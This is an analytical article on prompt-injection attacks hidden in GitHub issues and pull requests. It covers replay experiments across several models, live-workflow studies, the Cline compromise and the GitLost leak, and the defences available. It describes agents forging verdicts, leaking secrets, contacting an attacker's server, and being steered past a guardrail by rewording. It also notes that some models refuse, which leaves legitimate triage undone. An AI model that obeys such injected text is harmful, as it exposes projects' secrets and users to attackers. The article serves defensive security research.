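They gave each model the title and raw text of the attacked item, as the project's agent would have received them. Nine items were no longer online in their original form, so they rebuilt those from the title and the hidden text. Each model played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, with short standing instructions and four tools for running shell commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools were mocks that recorded each call without executing it. Each model responded once to each item and once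 to the same item without its HTML comments, for a total of 430 runs.

Nakibly and Babo counted a response as compliant only if the model took the injected action and didn't take it without the comment. This excludes ordinary steps, such as listing a directory, that the model would have taken anyway. One of the five models first classified the responses, then Nakibly and Babo checked by hand every response it labeled compliant.

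Four of the five models never obeyed the hidden instructions. The smallest and fastest model, gpt-5.6-luna, obeyed 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only partly. In one case it contacted the attacker's server and printed environment variables.

| Attacker's goal | Attacks | Obeyed by gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 4 |
| Steal secrets | 19 | 4 |
| Hijack the agent for another task | 16 | 0 |

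Hidden instructions to forge a verdict may work better than instructions to reveal an access token because they resemble the agent's normal work. A triage agent adds labels all day, so a request for a particular label is not unusual, while a request to print a token looks like theft. The numbers are small, though.

The zero for hijacking is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because 11 of the 16 attacks are the same bait issue from one account and the replay stopped after the first response. Hijackings tend to take several steps, and a coding agent that is going to add a backdoor will probably read some files first. Excluding the bait issues, gpt-5.6-luna obeyed one attack in four.

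### Resisting by not answering

The models that resisted did so in different ways. Each figure in this table is out of 43:

| Model | Obeyed | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-haiku-5-5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| claude-sonnet-5-5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| claude-opus-5-5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

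When a model gives no answer, the attack fails, but the legitimate task, such as labeling an issue or reviewing a pull request, also goes undone. This does little harm if it affects only the attacker's own fake bug report, but if the agent reads many issues at once, as a duplicate checker might, one hidden comment could stop it from handling the others. It would be worse still if a review workflow treated the lack of an answer as approval.

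Removing the comments cut refusals from 22 to 6 for Opus and from 16 to 4 for Sonnet. The remaining refusals were apparently reactions to the visible text. So a filter can keep the agent working even if the model never obeys hidden instructions.

Sonnet answered 27 items and pointed out the injection in 24 of them, which gives the maintainer a reason to look at the source and delete the issue. Opus answered 21 and never mentioned the injection. It did the legitimate task and ignored the hidden instructions, so the maintainer would not have learned about the attack.

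### How much zero in 43 proves

No model obeyed an attack after the HTML comments were removed, but the experiment's design largely guaranteed that result. Every attack sat in an HTML comment, so removing the comments removed the whole instruction. The counting rule also excludes any action the model took on the stripped item, so a stripped run could never count as compliant. Nakibly and Babo conclude that the result confirms that filtering out comments works against the attacks they observed. The stripped runs are a useful control for the other half of the experiment, but they don't test whether a real product's filter finds every comment.

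The zeros for the four resistant models are more informative, but 43 attacks is a small sample. A model that obeys 6.7% of such attacks would still have a 5% chance of obeying none of the 43. That calculation treats the attacks as independent trials, which the eleven bait issues clearly aren't. It also counts a refusal as resistance, although nobody knows what the model would have done if it had answered:

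```
                                     Highest rate compatible with zero
All 43 attacks                       6.7%    (0.933^43 = 0.05)
Bait issues counted once: 33         8.7%    (0.913^33 = 0.05)
Items that Opus answered: 21         13%     (0.867^21 = 0.05)
```

The sample is also skewed because the census missed any attack that looked innocent to gpt-5.6-luna or gpt-5.6-terra. Those attacks would probably have succeeded more often against the same two models.

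### Attacks on live workflows

Mock tools leave out much of what decides whether an attack works. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, ran attacks against real GitHub workflows. For each run, their software creates a temporary repository, files an issue or pull request containing the attack, lets the workflow run, and usually checks through GitHub's API what the agent did. They tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, five times each. The tests covered prompt injection in general and didn't compare hidden instructions with visible ones.

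They also ran 69 attack cases both live and in three simulators. Fourteen succeeded live. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of these, and the other two missed all 14. A mock shell returns nothing when the model looks for a token that a real workflow would have left in a file. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight cases that failed live, where a real sandbox would have blocked the theft.

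Nakibly and Babo avoided the first error because they counted the model's requests regardless of the results. They may have made the second, because they counted it as compliance when gpt-5.6-luna contacted the attacker's server, even though some real workflows would have blocked the connection.

Isbarov and colleagues delivered attacks mainly through the descriptions of issues or pull requests and through configuration files, such as CLAUDE.md, in which projects keep instructions for their agents. An outsider can add such a file to a pull request, and the agent's software then loads it as if the project had written it.

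| Model | Attacks that worked from a description | Attacks that worked from a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| claude-opus-4-7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3-flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

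Six of the nine models resisted every attack in a description. The table leaves out an attack that only runs up the owner's bill, which worked on all three models tested with it. The three that failed an attack in the table are all small or fast models, such as gpt-5.6-luna. A fake audit notice got the two Gemini Flash models to overlook a security flaw in a pull request, but no description got them to leak a credential.

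Seven of the nine obeyed the configuration file, including several that had ignored the same request in a description. So resistance depends partly on what information the agent's software gives the model about the text's source. Results from another platform also suggest this. A pull request description with instructions for Claude Code to leak a token failed in all five runs on GitHub and all five on GitLab, but worked in all five on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent didn't separate the description from its own instructions, but they didn't check. A model's good score is therefore weak evidence that it will resist hidden instructions in a project that runs it in different software.

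Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43%. The true rates for these attacks are probably much lower. Every attack on GitHub either worked all five times or failed all five times, and when the researchers reworded two of the failed attacks in ten ways each, every version failed too.

### Small models and stubborn attackers

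A triage agent runs on every new issue, and strangers can run up the bill, so a project has good reason to choose a cheap, fast model. Isbarov and colleagues found that one pull request with a maximum-length description could cost the owner $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, and 32 cents even if the model refused. Neither they nor Nakibly and Babo counted which models projects use, but the models most likely to obey hidden instructions are probably common among triage agents, which are the first to read strangers' text.

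Small models can also resist these attacks, however. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as built for high-volume work, obeyed none of the 43 attacks. On a general prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against it 7.1% of the time, down from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. On coding tasks the figure was 0.2%.

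Larger models have also improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test with the same 15 attempts. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Opus 5.5. None of these figures is specific to hidden text on GitHub.

A model that resists every attack in one test can still be vulnerable to others. Haiku 4.5 resisted all four of GitInject's attacks in descriptions, but when Anthropic tested it on coding tasks with an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models, 58% of attempts succeeded. GitInject used a few fixed attacks, while this attacker had learned what works on Claude. Against Haiku 5.5, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, although the attacker hadn't trained on that model.

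*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for gpt-5.6-luna, which obeyed none of the injections in 40 cases from AgentDojo. Another model then rewrote the injections so that each one stayed on the subject of the user's task, applied only under some condition, and changed the content of the result without adding new actions. Such an injection might make an agent report the wrong total when it summarises an invoice. gpt-5.6-luna obeyed 7 of the 40 new versions, so its perfect score on the originals would have misled a project that chose it on that basis. The forged triage notes on GitHub are like the rewritten injections in that they are close to the agent's normal work.

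### Does hiding an instruction change the response?

Putting an instruction in an HTML comment could plausibly make a model less or more likely to obey it. The model can tell from the comment marks that people reading the page won't see the text, which might make it suspicious. But many projects put real instructions to their agents in HTML comments, so a model might take the comment for an official note.

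The nearest thing to a test is on web pages. Khodayari took 100 injections found on the open web and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model the page in four formats:

| Format | Injections followed | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, without markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
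| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Most of the injections in the wider study were invisible on the page. Khodayari suggests that the markup reveals that an injection is hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence.

The errors complicate this, because the longer formats didn't fit into some models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and a model can't follow an injection if its run fails. The errors probably don't explain the whole difference. Small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, the highest rate of any group. If models had followed the injection in 8% of the failed HTML runs, the figure for HTML would rise to about 2.7%, still below 3.9%. But the longer formats also surround the injection with much more text, which could distract a model from it whether or not the model recognises that it was hidden.

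Other studies of hidden text did not test a visible version. In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added an HTML comment to a skill file and gave two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, a code-formatting task. Both proposed actions from the comment, such as listing environment variables, and neither did so with the clean file. A defence that included a short instruction to distrust skills stopped this, and both models' responses then included a statement that they were ignoring suspicious hidden text. The experiment shows that a hidden comment can influence these models, but the same words in plain view might have worked at least as well.

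Graves didn't test visible instructions either. Hiding text in invisible Unicode probably does reduce obedience, simply because many models fail to decode it.

Nakibly and Babo could settle much of this for HTML comments by rerunning the 43 attacks with the comment marks deleted and the words left in place, which would take 215 runs. Until someone runs that test, a filter should never delete the marks alone, because the model would still receive the instruction but without the one clue that it was hidden.

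### Why resistance doesn't replace the filter

If a model obeys 1% of attacks and the attempts are independent, an attacker who files 50 issues has about a 39% chance that at least one works. Fifty visible attacks would quickly get the account blocked, but 50 dull bug reports with hidden comments might not, particularly if the project uses a model like Opus that ignores the comments without mentioning them. A filter that removes the comments makes all 50 attempts fail, whichever model the project uses.

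The filter helps most for a triage agent on a cheap model, where one real attack in five got through in the replay. For a coding agent on a strong model, the benefit is smaller, mostly fewer refusals and some protection against persistent attackers. That may still be worth having, but less so for a project that instructs its own agents in hidden comments, because the filter would delete those instructions too.

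## Showing hidden text to reviewers, and attacks that need no hiding

A project can leave hidden text in the agent's copy and show it to the maintainer instead of deleting it. This keeps any hidden text the project relies on, and whoever approves a task can judge everything the agent will receive. But it only works if a person reads the text before the agent does and would recognise an attack, which was the third premise of the case for filtering.

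### GitHub's warnings are about files

GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a notice for files that contain direction controls, the invisible characters that rearrange text on the screen. GitHub (2025) added a notice for hidden Unicode text in general, saying that software, and AI especially, may interpret such text differently from how it looks. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks* welcomed the change. The 2025 announcement links to Rehberger's work on tag characters and to a report by Pillar Security, which found that attackers could hide characters in the files that give coding agents their standing instructions.

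Both announcements describe a notice about a file's contents. Neither mentions issues, pull request descriptions or comments, where strangers can write text that a project's agents read, so maintainers can't count on seeing the notices there. They could check by posting a few tag characters in a private test repository.

GitHub shows the notice when the characters are present. It gives no minimum number and doesn't say whether a flag emoji or a correctly spelled Persian word would trigger the notice. It advises people to open the file in an editor that displays the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that they are necessary. For direction controls, it adds that people who use them intentionally can ignore the notice.

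Extending these notices to issues would have done little against the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census, because all of them were in HTML comments. A notice for HTML comments would be as easy to ignore as an alarm.

It would be more useful to show the hidden text itself just before someone assigns an issue to an agent. At the average rate, a maintainer who assigns 20 issues a month would see hidden text in about eight issues a year. In a project whose template contains comments, nearly every issue would contain hidden text, so the software would need to collapse any passage that exactly matches the template.

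### Reading the source of an issue

Until GitHub offers such a view, maintainers have to check the raw text themselves. They can request the issue from GitHub's API, which returns the raw text by default. Anyone with write access can also open the issue for editing, read the source in the text box, and cancel. Both methods reveal HTML comments and odd attributes but not invisible characters, so a careful maintainer would also paste the text into an editor that highlights those characters.

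Anthropic advises reviewing the raw content of everything from outside contributors, which is practical only with an approval step. If each review takes a minute, a project that receives 1,000 items a month would need nearly 17 hours to check them all, but only 20 minutes if it checked just the 20 issues it assigns to an agent.

Software can do most of the searching. Nakibly and Babo have released their detector, which uses no model and scans roughly 4,300 items a second on an ordinary laptop. Once a project's maintainers have downloaded its old issues, they could scan 10,000 of them in a few seconds and read only the hidden passages.

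### Attacks that stay online

On 10 November 2026, nearly seven weeks after the newest of the 43 attacks appeared, Nakibly and Babo fetched them all again. The hidden text was intact in 34. One item had changed and eight were gone, but the attacker's account had removed seven of these, all bait issues. Only one attacked project, Microsoft's wassette, had removed its item.

Leaving out the bait issues, 30 of the 32 remaining attacks were intact, or 94%. Harmless hidden text survives at about the same rate:

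| Hidden text | Still intact on 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attacks, without the bait issues | 94% |
| Text that steers what an agent writes | 90% |
| Restrictions on agents | 95% |
| Projects' markers for their own agents (a sample of 200) | 98% |

So projects seem to remove attacks about as rarely as they remove harmless notes to agents, as one would expect if maintainers never saw either.

Some of the attacks were in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, and a duplicate checker is particularly likely to read old issues because it compares new reports with them.

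This looks like inattention, but the figures don't prove it. A maintainer could have found the hidden comment, confirmed that the agent had ignored it, and closed the issue, thinking that was enough. A company with a security team might keep the text as evidence. Deleting an issue also takes administrator rights, which not every maintainer has. Some of the attacked repositories are small personal projects, where there may be nobody paying attention.

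Asking the maintainers would be the easiest way to find out, but Nakibly and Babo don't report doing so, or telling them about the attacks. Inattention still seems the most likely explanation for most of the 34. A maintainer who knew about the hidden text could have edited it out in a few seconds, and had good reason to if the project was still running the agent.

### Seeing text without recognising the attack

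Even a reviewer who looks at the text may miss the problem. daniel.haxx.se's *Detecting malicious Unicode* describes a test on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. James Fuller, a contributor, submitted a large clean-up of the project's scripts in which he had replaced one letter of a web address with a different Unicode character that looks identical. No human reviewer or automated check flagged the substitution.

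GitHub's comparison view marks such a line as changed, but the old and new versions look the same to a person. A commenter under the post points out that the May 2025 warning wouldn't have helped, presumably because the substitute letter isn't hidden. According to an update to daniel.haxx.se, GitHub replied the same day that it had raised the problem internally and was working on a fix.

The curl reviewers were deciding whether to merge the change, so they had reason to read it closely. Someone skimming a bug report probably reads less closely. But a hidden comment that tells an agent to print its access token is far easier to recognise than a swapped letter, and most of the 43 attacks would have looked suspicious to anyone who saw them. Attackers wrote them that way because they didn't expect people to read them. If projects start displaying hidden text, attackers will presumably write instructions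 that look more like ordinary requests.

### The Cline compromise

Some attackers don't need to hide anything. In early 2026, the repository for Cline, a popular AI coding tool, used an agent to triage new issues. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that the agent ran on claude-code-action, had permission to run shell commands and write files, and could be started by any GitHub user who opened an issue. An attacker could take control of the agent with instructions in the issue's title.

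The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February 2026. He says in a statement listed by the AI Incident Database that he had tested it on a copy of the project, not on Cline's repository. On 17 February, someone used stolen credentials to release an unauthorised version of Cline on npm. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the release installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machine of every developer who updated Cline during the eight hours the release was available.

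LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer than 4,000 machines could have been affected, since one machine can download a package more than once.

The sources differ on when the break-in happened. According to Snyk, an unknown person exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft of the credentials to 27 January, 13 days before the disclosure and three weeks before the release. If that date is right, keeping the flaw secret for longer would not have prevented the theft, though Cline could still have replaced the credentials in those three weeks.

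GitHub shows issue titles to everyone, so a filter for hidden text would have left the title unchanged, and revealing hidden text to maintainers would have shown them nothing new. The agent started when the issue arrived, so a maintainer who noticed the strange title later would have been too late to stop it.

### Was anything hidden in GitLost?

Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that his team at Noma Security made public in July 2026. In a public repository, the team filed an issue that read like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. The agent then fetched the README of a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) adds that the repositories were Noma's own, so no outside organisation lost anything.

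Reports disagree about whether the instructions were hidden:

- InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) calls them concealed.
- SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes plain-English commands hidden in the body of the issue.
- The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes a question about the private README, buried in a list.

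Levi writes of hiding commands in plain English, and none of these accounts mentions an HTML comment, invisible characters or any other way of keeping text off the page. The request was probably visible, placed among more ordinary requests. Readers can check this in the source of the test issue, which Noma has published.

Nobody had to read the issue's text, visible or hidden, before the agent acted on it. Assigning the issue started the workflow, and in Noma's test an automated rule assigned it, not a person. SiliconANGLE notes that no human signs off before the agent acts. A project that relies on assignment as a safeguard should therefore check that only people can assign issues to the agent.

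GitHub had also built guardrails against this kind of leak. According to Expert Insights, Copilot refused the instruction when it stood alone, but after a small change in wording, the model treated it as part of its existing task.

### When hiding matters

Both cases fit the earlier distinction: hiding defeats an approval step, while an automatic trigger has no reader to deceive. What each remedy can do depends on the same thing:

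| How the agent starts | Hidden instruction | Visible instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the task | Removing the text or showing it to the approver can stop the attack | The approver can stop it, if they read the text and recognise it |
| Automatically | Removing the text can stop the attack, but showing it to people only helps afterwards | Removing or showing hidden text makes no difference |

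When an attacker gives visible instructions to an agent that runs automatically, the project's only defenses are whatever resistance the model has to following them and limits on what the agent can do.

### Limiting the agent first

Many people who study these attacks would start with the limits, since those apply however the instruction arrives. Isbarov and colleagues use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three properties that together make an agent worth attacking: it can read private data, it reads untrusted text, and it can send information out. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi applies the idea to his own case, where the information got out through the comment on the issue.

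Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. A triage agent has to read strangers' issues, so the project has to remove either the agent's access to private data or its means of sending data out. The project can greatly limit how much gets out by restricting the form of the agent's answer. An agent that picks one of 20 labels can pass on only about four bits per issue, while a comment can hold a whole README.

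Nakibly and Babo's first recommendation is to give agents that read issues no secrets, and no write access they don't need. An agent that labels issues has no use for a token that can push code or merge pull requests, and often no use for a shell. Applied to their 43 attacks, this advice would help with some goals much more than others:

- Nineteen attackers wanted secrets. If the agent has none, and its token can only read a public repository, there is hardly anything to steal.
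- Eight wanted to forge a verdict. Giving verdicts is the agent's job, so taking away its secrets and its shell wouldn't stop it. Nakibly and Babo advise that a model's verdict should never open a security gate by itself.
- Sixteen wanted to hijack an agent for another task, mostly a coding agent, which needs some write access to be of any use.

A triage agent that could only suggest labels would have stopped the attack on Cline at its first step. But according to Snyk, the attack also relied on cache poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts files that one automated job saves for others to reuse. So a project can keep its publishing credentials away from the triage agent and still lose them if the agent can alter something that a more trusted job later uses.

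GitHub follows the same approach in Agentic Workflows, the system that Noma attacked. One of GitHub's listed principles for the system is not to trust agents with secrets. When GitHub opened it to the public in June 2026, the company said that agents run in a sandbox with read-only permissions by default and that a separate process checks their output (GitHub, 2026).

GitLost depended on the agent being able to read other repositories. Read-only permission would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the agent only needed to read a private file and post a comment. Expert Insights blames both the workflow's excessive permissions and the weak guardrail. The Next Web reports that Noma asked GitHub to warn teams in its documentation about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not done so when the article appeared.

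These settings now matter to many more projects. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that every repository on github.com, including those on free plans, has been able to use the system since 28 October 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that the default protections don't cover workflows where a project grants write permission directly or adds its own jobs. A maintainer who wants the agent to do more can therefore switch off a protection by accident.

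### What visibility is still good for

Permission limits work best for agents with narrow jobs. A coding agent has to change code, and permission settings can't separate a change the maintainer wanted from one a stranger slipped into the request. For coding agents, it makes sense to work on showing the approver everything.

Visible text also gives people a chance to notice an attack after the fact. If the March attack on gemini-cli had been in plain view, someone might have reported the account and checked what the agent was able to do before the next attack in July. This isn't guaranteed, since the Cline attack was in an issue title, where anyone could see it, and the bad release still went out.

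It is less clear that visible attacks are easier to investigate once people know about them. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traced the Cline attacker's public GitHub history and found an earlier break-in at a test repository that the company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. This break-in, and the fact that OpenClaw is harmless, suggested a security researcher's demonstration rather than a criminal campaign. But an account's history is just as public when its owner hides the instructions, and GitHub keeps hidden comments in the raw text. The difficulty with hidden text is knowing there is anything to investigate. A project can reduce this problem by logging the exact text each agent receives, so that when an agent does something odd, a maintainer can look up what it had just read.
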